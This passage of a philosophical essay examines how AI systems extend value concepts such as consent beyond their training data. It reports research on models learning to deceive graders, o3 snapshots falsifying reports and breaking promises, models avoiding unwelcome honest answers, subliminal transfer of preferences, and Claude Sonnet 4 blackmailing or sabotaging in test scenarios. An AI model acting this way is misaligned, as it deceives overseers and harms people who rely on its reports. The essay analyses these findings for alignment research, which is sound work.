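| Case | "Don't be misleading" | "Don't get caught being misleading" | What the grader does |
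|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | no penalty | no penalty | no penalty |
| Deception that the grader notices | penalty | penalty | penalty |
| Deception that the grader misses | penalty | no penalty | no penalty |

The grader is the person or program that scores the system's answers. If training never includes a deception that the grader misses, both rules fit the data, and the inductive bias determines which one the system learns. If training does include one, the rewards favor the wrong rule, because the grader cannot correctly label a deception it has missed. In the hospital example, by contrast, the records only lacked an unconscious patient.

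The honest rule is shorter in English, and the other rule seems to add an exception to it. Byrnes is skeptical that the honest rule is simpler in the sense that matters, since a learner needs a model of the other person's beliefs to follow either rule. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason for doubt. A single goal that applies in every context may also be simple, and "do what the grader rewards" could replace separate rules about honesty, politeness and good code.

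Even if the honest rule is simpler, its advantage may not last. Suppose, using the same invented figures as in the consent example, that it is 60 bits shorter but needs 0.02 more bits to encode each training episode because some deceptions go undetected. A learner that minimized total description length would abandon the honest rule after 3,000 episodes. Byrnes similarly argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that simplicity can break a tie but won't outweigh repeated experience of rewarded deception. Game-playing systems already learn exceptions of this kind, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

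Developers could set traps in which deception looks safe but the grader is watching. Byrnes expects a system to learn from them only which deceptions get caught. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards disappear. This comparison is less convincing for a language model because the prisoner wanted to leave from the start, while a model that has already learned to value honesty might have no wish to deceive.

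Byrnes is fairly confident that a system would learn "don't get caught" first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching a deception. The prediction is about a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. A language model may learn in a different order, since it is trained on text about honesty before it receives any rewards.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research comes close to testing this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the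 reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), notes that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, so reading its reasoning is not enough to detect this.

The measure, applied to honesty, is

gap = (honesty rate when the grader wants honesty) − (honesty rate when the grader wants completion)

The gap is 1 for a model that always sides with the grader, −1 for one that always sides with the leadership, and 0 for one that ignores both. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without the tool. The gap was small for an early snapshot of the model and large for a late one. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

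Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On a harmless question of coding style, this model's gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained this way changed much less, which matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each had learned to exploit the flaws.

These results do not fit Byrnes's guess about the order, because sensitivity to the grader grew during training instead of appearing first. They support the worry that rewards can lead a model away from honesty even when it had the concept from the start. However, the small gap in the early snapshot does not prove that the model was following "don't be misleading" at that point. Released models also go through safety training, which this run left out.

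The experiment also varied what the model believed the grader wanted, whereas the difference between Byrnes's two rules depends on what the grader can detect. Researchers could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the model that graders check every statement and another that they never check, while telling both that graders want honesty. If the copies were equally honest at every stage of training, "don't get caught" would be a poor explanation of their behavior. If the copy that expected no checks lied more from the earliest snapshots onward, Byrnes would be right about which rule comes first.

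## Whether the choice counts as the AI's own preferences

A system that followed "don't get caught being misleading" would rank going unnoticed above being caught and act on that ranking, so we could fairly say it wanted something. The hospital's linear model also learned a rule nobody chose, but it would be odd to say the model wanted consent to depend on a majority of three conditions. Premise 4 is only that the selection settles a question of value that no person decided. The claim that an AI has smuggled in its own preferences also requires a preference and something that has it.

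### Preferences and biases

Here a preference means a state that ranks outcomes and guides action. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will take the tea whichever side of the tray it is on, and may ask for it if it is missing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of desire and begins with the least demanding, dispositionalism, which holds that to want something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences. The definition used here follows the versions that don't, so it does not require consciousness.

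An inductive bias is also a ranking, but of rules rather than outcomes. When engineers say that a network "prefers" short rules, they mean that training produces short rules more often than long ones. A river "prefers" soft rock in the same sense, although nothing in the river represents soft rock or would look for another way to reach it.

### What smuggling would take

The charge that a learning system smuggles in values requires three things. The alleged source of the values must affect which extension the system applies, and the people relying on the system must not have been told about this effect. The effect must also be attributable to someone, meaning that it expresses a value which that person, or perhaps that machine, actually holds.

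*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) shows why disclosure matters with an example in which a user asks a language model which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has 8.7 and severe need, so merit favors A and need favors B. If the user specifies which criterion to use, the answer can be correct relative to that criterion. If the model applies a criterion without disclosing it, the answer may still be useful, but the paper counts it as biased.

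The paper writes the model's answer as

y = arg max V(a, x)

where x is the question, a ranges over the possible answers, and V is a function that scores them. This can make it look as though every answer expresses a value. But any answer at all maximizes a function that gives it a score of 1 and everything else 0, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann built their greedy pair. The formula therefore does not show that the model has preferences.

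### Does an untrained network want anything?

Before training, all three weights in the hospital's linear model are zero. Every patient gets a total of zero, so the model does not rank any patient or verdict above another. Gradient descent still takes it to the majority rule, so the bias is fully present before the model has any preference that could produce it.

Real networks start from random weights, which can affect how the trained model classifies new cases. Suppose, to exaggerate, that the random draw gives "said yes" a weight of 0.6 and leaves the other two at zero. The untrained model now ranks patients who said yes above the rest. The weights must add up to 1 to fit the records, so training divides the missing 0.4 equally among the three and stops at about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. Because the initial ranking survives training, the misled patient's total is 0.73 − 0.13 − 0.13 = 0.47,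 and the model classifies the case as consent.

That initial ranking came from a random number generator, and with the next draw, "would approve on reflection" might rank higher instead. We could call the ranking a preference only under a very minimal definition. It also differs from the inductive bias the two models share, which is the tendency to divide each adjustment equally among the weights.

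### Same records, different wiring

Changing only the architecture shows what this kind of bias responds to. Suppose the engineers give the linear model extra connections from one of the boxes on the form, but keep the records, the training procedure and the starting point of zero the same. Each connection has its own weight, and a box's total influence is the sum of the weights on its connections.

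If "said yes" has three connections and the other two boxes have one each, gradient descent raises all five weights together and stops at one fifth each. "Said yes" then has an influence of 3/5, more than the other two boxes combined.

| Connections | Influence of "said yes", "was informed", "would approve" | Misled patient | Unconscious patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each box | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1/3: no consent | −1/3: no consent |
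| Three from "said yes" | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/5: consent | −3/5: no consent |
| Three from "would approve" | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | −3/5: no consent | 1/5: consent |

All three models fit every past record perfectly. The first applies the majority rule, the second gives the same verdicts as the "said yes" rule, and the third gives the same verdicts as "would approve on reflection". So the extension depends on the architecture, as it did in Teney and colleagues' experiment with activation functions.

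This does not show that the second model prefers the "said yes" rule. Suppose a clerk swaps two columns in the records, so that "would approve on reflection" now feeds the three connections that used to carry "said yes". If the same network is trained again, it learns the approval rule. Its bias favors whatever arrives through those three connections, whether the columns describe patients or tanks. If the model had a preference about consent, it would still learn the "said yes" rule after the swap, using the new column.

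### The engineers' values

People chose the network's architecture, so perhaps the values in the network are theirs. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free from commercial pressure and self-interest, could build a learning algorithm with no values in it. Johnson argues that the answer is probably no for algorithms that people use to make real decisions.

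The argument starts from underdetermination. Every learner needs assumptions to go beyond its data, and Johnson calls these assumptions "canons of inference". Defenders of value-free science accept this but say that the canons can be purely epistemic, aiming only at truth. The usual list comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and includes accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, replies that nobody can cleanly separate such canons from social and political values.

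One version of this reply concerns how people justify their choice of canons. Kuhn's list includes agreement with accepted theories, while Longino defends a preference for theories that depart from them. If the accepted theories have ignored women, the choice between these canons helps determine whether that neglect continues, so anyone who defends either one will have to appeal to more than truth.

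In Johnson's other version, a canon can absorb values from the setting in which people use it. Regulators in the United States approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes, and about twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. The single dose was simpler because researchers had treated the male body as the standard case. The "said yes" rule for consent may be simple for a similar reason. It treats patients who can speak and who share a language with the surgeon as the standard case, and applies a rule made for them to everyone else.

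In reply, Sterkenburg points out that a value can relate to an engineer's choice as a cause, a motive or a justification. Suppose the hospital buys cheap computers to save money, and an engineer then picks a network that trains quickly because they want to get home on time. The hospital's thrift is one cause of the choice, and the engineer's wish to get home is the motive. Patients' health may justify the choice, because the engineer could argue that a quicker system will help patients sooner.

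Sterkenburg finds the causal claim true but trivial, since every project begins with someone wanting something. The claims about motives and justifications are more interesting, but engineers often have epistemic reasons for their choices. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. To get the digits right, they gave it an architecture that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the image, because a pattern that helps to identify a digit in one place probably helps elsewhere too. Sterkenburg therefore thinks Johnson is too quick to infer the presence of social values from the need for assumptions. If Hume was right that no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification, political values cannot provide one either.

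Sterkenburg wrote in the abstract of the paper's 2024 version that a general argument from underdetermination does not show that learning algorithms are value-laden. In the December 2025 version, Sterkenburg still criticizes the argument but accepts its conclusion because of how engineers work in practice. For example, LeCun's group measured error by squared differences, partly because their training method needs a smooth function and counting mistakes does not give one. They also had to choose activation functions and starting weights. Considerations of truth did not determine any of these decisions, so convenience and the amount of computation required helped to settle them. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong in the same category as ethical and social values.

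The digit example is less reassuring when the system is learning a value. An engineer can believe that a pattern useful in one part of an image is useful in another without taking a moral position. The equivalent belief for consent might be that a lie cancels a yes. An engineer who builds that into a network is also trying to get the answer right, but is relying on a moral belief. The engineer can avoid this only by aiming to predict the staff's labels, whatever they are, but then the labels don't determine how to classify the misled patient's case.

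In the practical decisions, however, the engineers' values usually have nothing to do with consent. The engineer who wanted to get home on time may have produced a network that approves operations on misled patients. The engineer's values explain why the hospital has this network, but they don't include the view that a patient's yes is enough. The engineer may still be to blame for not checking what the network had learned, but the charge of smuggling requires that the engineer actually held the value the outcome seems to express.

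Engineers' values about consent can affect the choice directly through what philosophers call inductive risk. In Johnson's version of a classic example, we should demand more certainty that a buckle works if it is for a seat belt than if it is for trousers, because a faulty seat belt could kill someone. The hospital must similarly decide what total its linear model should require before counting a case as consent. With equal weights, a patient who said yes without knowing the facts, but would have approved anyway, gets a total of 1/3, which the model counts as consent. An engineer who thought it much worse to operate without consent than to ask again could require at least 1/2. Only patients who meet all three conditions would then pass, and the model would still fit every past record, since the totals for those records are all 1 or −1.

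If an engineer raises the threshold for that reason, a person has chosen the extension and premise 4 is false for this network. If the engineer leaves the threshold at zero because that is the usual software default, premise 4 stands. The hospital could instead have the network report only its total and let a doctor decide. The doctor would then make part of the decision, but the weights would already have determined which conditions matter most. Johnson cites evidence that judges change their rulings in response to algorithmic risk scores, so a doctor might not treat the total as mere advice.

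### Nobody's values

When an engineer leaves every setting at its default and the network learns the "said yes" rule, the rule may express nobody's values, but the choice still matters. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward, whose distinctions Sterkenburg adopts, also calls a choice value-laden if it affects something people value, whatever the motives behind it. In one of Ward's examples, city officials build pickleball courts in a park without thinking about the town's unity, and the courts revive old rivalries that split the town.

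Ward uses these distinctions to assess a well-known reply to arguments like Johnson's. The reply is that when the evidence leaves a choice open, a scientist could flip a coin, so the choice need not depend on values. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that people also have reasons for flipping coins. Someone who picks a restaurant that way wants lunch and does not want to spend long deciding.

Ward argues that both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "value-laden". A coin toss can remove values from the motives for picking one option over another, but it doesn't change the consequences of the option picked. It avoids the need to justify the option with values only because the person tossing the coin has given up on justifying it. Whether values still play a causal role depends on whether they led to the use of the coin.

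The random starting point of training can act as such a coin, deciding between two extensions regardless of anyone's view of consent. A strong inductive bias is more like a loaded coin that nobody knew was loaded. The hospital still has no motive for the result, but hospitals that use similar networks will tend to make the same errors.

This reading suits premise 4 better than the other two. The selection settles a question of value in that it changes what happens to patients, and no person decided it. But this reading does not support the charge of smuggling, because the selection has an effect and usually goes undisclosed, but the value behind it is nobody's. The reading also stops being accurate once someone finds out about the selection. An administrator who learns that the network approves operations on misled patients, and keeps using it because replacing it would be expensive, has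 made a decision about consent.

### When the source is a trained model

The untrained linear model had no real preferences, but trained language models may be different. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models shared many preferences. They were more willing to shorten a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, than a creative one of similar length. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers' estimate of this last effect implies that a model would pick the other question about 86% of the time if nothing else differed.

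To measure coherence, Wang and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. More capable models produced fewer cycles on the question task (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles). Many of the preferences had no obvious source in training, which often rewards models for doing tedious work. The researchers did not test models that had only had their initial training on text, so they could not tell at which stage of training the preferences appeared.

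Some of these choices fail the tea drinker's test. Several models strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position, which Wang and colleagues had to correct for. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models' choices about economic trade-offs changed with how the options were presented, and argues that a model can reason well without having stable preferences. Models' internal activations provide better evidence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites work that found a pattern of activations that predicts a model's choices across tasks and personas. Changing this pattern can change which of two options the model picks. The pattern therefore comes close to being a state that ranks outcomes and guides action.

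If a trained model has preferences, they can affect what it learns next, much as early goals persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents. They can also affect what other models learn, because companies now use language models to produce training data. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to create conversations, write responses and rank possible responses, all of which can help train future versions of Claude. The company also asked earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the constitution.

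This practice grew out of a method called Constitutional AI. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original procedure:

1. A model trained only to be helpful responds to prompts that invite harmful answers.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each response in light of a principle picked at random from the constitution, and the original model revises the response. This repeats several times with new principles.
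3. Developers train a new model on the revised responses, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a model judges which one better follows a randomly chosen principle.
5. Those judgments supply the rewards for further training.

People write the principles, but a model interprets them in steps 2 and 4. "Minimize harm" could cover only physical injury, or also damage to feelings and reputations. An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much can depend on such a reading. They asked GPT-4 to control an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, apparently unaware of it. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. When told that time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that holding them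 any longer would do more harm than good.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to label its old records by the principle "count a patient as consenting only if the agreement was genuine". The hospital can publish the principle and the fact that a model did the labeling, but how the model applied the word "genuine" would remain undisclosed, perhaps because nobody had checked.

The labels might still reflect only the model's interpretation of what people mean by "genuine", rather than a preference. To test this, the hospital could give the model the same records twice, saying once that the labels will train a system that approves operations and once that they will go into an archive. If the model is only interpreting the word, its labels should be the same both times. If they changed in a consistent direction, that would suggest a preference about what happens to the patients, or at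 least about what the labels bring about. The hospital would still have to rule out the possibility that the model was inferring a different meaning of "genuine" from each purpose.

A preference could also have its effect without any false labels. The labeling model might avoid unwelcome verdicts, as Wang and colleagues' models avoided unwelcome questions, by marking a case "unsure" whenever the evidence suggests that a surgeon lied. If the engineers then discarded the unsure cases, which seems sensible, every remaining label would be correct, but the data would no longer include the misled patients, whose cases counted against the "said yes" rule.

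Asking several models to label the same records will not necessarily expose this. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a principle is clear. A single model can also give inconsistent verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested six judge models on a simplified version of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and found that they applied the rules inconsistently. Such inconsistency is a problem for the hospital, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than verdicts that consistently lean one way would be.

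Experiments on subliminal learning come closest to showing a preference literally being smuggled into a model. A "teacher" model with some preference, such as a fondness for cats, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquires the same preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how similar the two models have to be for this to happen. They compared students with control models trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted the runs in which a student gave the favored animal a higher probability than any control did.

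When student and teacher were copies of the same small model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median increase in those runs of 35.3 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. For one group of models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and 40 to 92% of the effect remained.

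*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters, so LoRA does not seem to be necessary. But their main model had only 160 million parameters, and a liking for bears is very different from a view of consent. Nobody has shown that a teacher can pass on one extension of a value rather than another in this way.

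If that happened, it would meet all the conditions for smuggling. The teacher's preference would affect the student's verdicts, people inspecting the data would see only numbers, and the value would belong to the teacher, at least in the thin sense of "preference" used here. In the experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its preference, so we could trace it to them. The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are harder to trace, because developers do not seem to have intended many of them.

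### People have biases too

The staff's own judgments also depend on biases they did not choose. Hume thought that people instinctively expect the future to resemble the past, and Quine's inborn sense of similarity is another such bias. Culture adds others. A doctor trained where families make medical decisions together may find it obvious that a husband can speak for his unconscious wife, while a doctor trained elsewhere may find the opposite obvious. If these biases don't count as adding foreign preferences to the concept of consent, it seems unfair to say that a network's biases do.

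The comparison undermines the idea that a human value was free of bias until machines contaminated it. But human biases may have a different standing from a network's. What counts as funny depends at least partly on what amuses people, so a machine that rated jokes by their number of vowels would not have discovered an unusual kind of humor. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. If consent is like this, people's shared sense that a lie spoils an agreement is part of what makes the misled patient's "yes" defective, while a network's tendency to use whichever box has the most connections is not.

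This cannot be true of every human bias. If doctors in some period tended to hear a woman's refusal as hesitation, that tendency did not turn her refusals into consent. Defenders of the response-dependent view usually count only the reactions people would stand by on reflection. But then someone has to specify the conditions for that reflection, and how they are specified may favor one extension over another, as defining "the staff's verdict" did.

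A realist, who thinks that facts independent of anyone's reactions determine what consent is, would not give human biases this authority. On that view, the staff's instincts and the network's inductive bias are both fallible ways of judging what counts as consent. The staff's instincts might be more reliable, since the staff have experienced being deceived and ignored, but that would have to be shown. The network could be more accurate in some cases, for example if it had no tendency to side with surgeons.

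Human and AI interpreters also differ in how their readings are checked, whichever side of this dispute is right. He and colleagues point out that judges interpret vague laws differently, but within limits. Judges usually have to follow earlier rulings, established rules of interpretation narrow the readings they can adopt, and higher courts can review their reasoning. He and colleagues found no comparable protections in the training methods they examined. Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives reasons for its principles, which provide some of the guidance a court gets from records of a legislature's debates. A doctor with an odd view of consent has colleagues who can object to it, and other hospitals have doctors with different views, whereas the same network might be used in all of those hospitals.

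Even if consent is response-dependent, staff might eventually come to share a network's bias. New staff would learn what consent is partly from the network's verdicts, much as junior doctors now learn it from senior ones. After a generation, the "said yes" rule might feel obvious to them, and they would stand by it on reflection. Patients who complained that they had been misled would then be taken less seriously, because the reactions that once counted against the rule would have changed to fit it.

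## Making the choice of extension deliberate

Staff who pick up the "said yes" rule from a network never get to decide for themselves whether a yes is enough. To do that, they would have to notice that their records don't settle the question, then find a way to get their answer into the network.

### Asking people where models disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents an early method for finding such gaps automatically. One of its examples is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

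The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own verdict. Engineers supply labeled cases and a batch of unlabeled ones of the kind the system will meet later. Leaving out an optional term, training minimizes

label errors of all heads + λ × mutual information between heads on the unlabeled cases

Mutual information measures how well one head's output predicts another's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on it. Every head has to fit the labels, but the penalty pushes the heads toward different features. The method penalizes mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement because two heads that always gave opposite outputs would be using the same feature. People then label a few of the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the engineers keep the head that best matches their labels.

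Training several networks separately and comparing them is a poor substitute. On a simple test problem, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all used roughly the same mix of features. The hospital's linear model is an extreme case, since every copy that starts from zero learns the majority rule, so the copies' predictions never differ.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method classified worst. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 36.0% when they applied the same selection step to independently trained models. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two other methods did with 128. On a standard collection of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0% and a rival method scored 81.1%.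 The rival needed extra labels for tuning, however, and scored 40.6% without them.

At the hospital, engineers could train the heads on past records and use incoming patients as the unlabeled cases. If one head learned "said yes" and another learned "would approve on reflection", they would disagree about both the misled patient and the unconscious one. The staff's answers about these two patients would be enough to choose among the three rules for consent.

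A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules. Ten well-chosen questions could therefore pick one rule out of about a thousand, but choosing among the 2^924 rules in the ten-feature example would take 924 answers, which means labeling every remaining case. So asking people works only if nearly all the rules have already been excluded. Here they are excluded by the network's inductive bias, which determines which features the heads find, and by the engineers' choice of how many heads to train.

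The heads can give different answers only if the unlabeled cases include misled patients and the form has a way to record a surgeon's lie. The staff's answers may also depend on which patient they consider first, as Edwin's view of the word "ave" depended on which airplane he saw first.

Later work looks at systems in use rather than in training. In 2024 Trinh and colleagues studied agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and decide whether asking an expert is worthwhile. Companies have also started to check whether people disagree with the companies' written principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared the answers with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A survey like this can reveal that people reject a rule, but only in cases that someone thought to ask about.

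### Training on the worst case

The training data may already contain cases that separate the extensions, but these may be too rare to influence what a network learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes changing the training objective so that rare cases count for more.

They consider an agent that trains on many levels of a game. Most levels reward an unintended goal as much as the intended one, and the rest are called separating levels. Let α be the share of separating levels in training and β their share in later use. In each separating level, some agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly loses more than a fixed amount C of the intended reward. Total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible.

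Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can accept an agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly and later falls more than βC short of the best possible reward. This is possible because the agent loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in separating levels, so its average training loss is at most α. Suppose that 1% of training levels are separating, training gets within 2% of the best average, 90% of later levels are separating, and C is 0.8. An agent that passes training could then fall more than 0.72 short of the best possible reward in later use. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on the agent's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

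The alternative objective looks for the policy π that makes the largest regret in any level θ as small as possible:

minimize over π: max over θ of [best possible reward in θ − reward of π in θ]

An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret stays within ε however common separating levels become, as long as they belong to the set of levels used to define the objective.

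To put this into practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels in which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried several versions in three small grid worlds:

- In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze.
- In another, it was usually on a dish.
- In the last, the agent collected keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training, so an agent could learn to collect far more than it needed.

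With ordinary training, agents in the corner maze and the key world pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were separating. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of the levels were separating. The strongest method combined an exact calculation of the best possible reward with an adversary that could edit levels, and it worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was separating.

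The other versions fell short of the theorem. When separating levels were very rare, an adversary seldom found one. If there were none, it could succeed only by creating them through its edits. Outside a test, engineers also usually have to estimate the best possible reward, and one version used the highest reward seen so far. In the key world, agents rarely did well by luck in levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and hid the regret. The editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

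In the consent example, an adversary could find cases of misled patients that a network misjudges and train it on many more of them. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in cases that separate the extensions, so someone must already have decided the right verdict in those cases. The method can give a rare judgment more influence on training, but it can't supply the missing judgment about the unconscious patient. People must also choose how heavily to score each error. If the hospital scores an operation without consent as ten times worse than an unnecessary delay, the adversary will concentrate on different patients than if the hospital scores them equally.

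### Teaching the reasons

A stated reason can sometimes rule out an extension without a separating case. If a nurse adds "because nobody told her the risks" to a record labeled "no consent", the note suggests that being informed matters, which the label alone could not show.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) tested a simple version of this idea with images. Each explanation marked the part of a picture that justified its label. Training alternated between learning the labels and adjusting the network so that its internal features for the whole picture resembled those for the marked part. In one task, foxes had triangular heads and cats had round ones. Networks trained on 50 pictures of each animal then had to tell plain triangles from circles. Their average accuracy was 62.3% with labels alone and 81.3% with explanations. Accuracy also varied much less between training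 runs when explanations were used.

With 1,000 pictures, nine tenths of them from one class, however, networks trained with explanations did slightly worse than the others on the triangles and circles. These explanations also only point to a feature, so a network directed to the "was informed" box would still have to learn how that box combines with the patient's yes.

Written reasons can express more. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains most of its guidance so that Claude will understand the relevant considerations well enough to construct the rules itself and to act well in situations the rules wouldn't cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, similarly says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

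Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the revised Spec of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. This partly answers the smuggling charge, since the person can see which criterion the model used.

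The revised Spec also takes a position on a question close to the dispute about consent. It warns against following instructions only literally, but also against privately deciding what someone really wants. A model may predict that a user would regret sending an angry email, and may say so, but it must not treat that prediction as the user's decision. At the hospital, a similar principle would count against using "would approve on reflection" for any patient who can still be asked. It is less helpful for the unconscious patient, who cannot be asked.

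In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The hospital's records have the same weakness, because all three conditions always give the same verdict.

The best evidence that including reasons in training affects a model's behavior in untrained cases comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study. It used fictional situations that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

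Those training situations still resembled the tests, so Kutasov and colleagues built a different data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of temptations. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment. It must have generalized a good deal from the advice conversations, since they never put the AI itself in a dilemma.

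The improved answers differed from the originals in more than their reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%. Claude's interpretation of the principles was therefore part of the training data, as with other AI-generated feedback. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

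A model can extend a value in a way nobody intended. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training was consistent with both "an AI should not do this" and something closer to "Claude does not do this", and changing the name created a case where those two rules lead to different behavior.

Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not blackmail people, so these tests measure how well a model reaches an extension that its developers already intended. The cheese experiment is closer to the problem of choosing between extensions, because models that read different explanations of the same preferences adopted different values. A hospital could try the same thing by giving two networks identical verdicts about consent, explaining the verdicts to one by what patients said and to the other by what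 patients would approve of, then testing both on the unconscious patient. OpenAI's new principles also need testing. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

### Keeping several extensions open

If the staff are not ready to choose a rule, a network does not have to choose one for them. Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation, in which a system notices when features that used to occur together no longer do, works out the different ways its concept could be extended, and then asks for guidance or acts cautiously. *CoinRun*, a paper by Armstrong and several colleagues, reports that an agent designed this way can solve the coin problem.

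The hospital could use a simple caution rule based again on regret, but calculated over extensions instead of game levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly suggest, for future work, treating the goal as underspecified in rare separating cases and encouraging safe behavior despite the uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1 and referring a case to a doctor always carries a loss of 0.2. For the unconscious patient, the regrets are as follows.

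| Network's action | If "said yes" is right | If "said yes and was informed" is right | If "would approve on reflection" is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record consent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Record no consent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refer to a doctor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Referring the case to a doctor has the smallest worst-case regret. If a patient meets all three conditions, recording consent has no regret under any of the rules, so the network can do this without a referral. Doctors would see only the cases where the rules give different answers.

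This depends heavily on which rules are on the list. If someone adds gronsent, the network will refer every patient who says yes from 2036 onward. If someone leaves off "would approve on reflection", the network will confidently record that the unconscious patient did not consent. The hospital now chooses a set of rules instead of one rule, which is easier to defend but still a choice about values.

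Caution also favors some answers over others. If the unconscious patient is bleeding, the loss from waiting for a doctor might be far greater than 0.2. Doing nothing in the meantime has the same effect as deciding that the patient has not consented and that nothing else justifies operating. A system that allows for values it has not yet discovered has a further problem, because it can never establish that it has waited long enough.

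### Byrnes's dilemma

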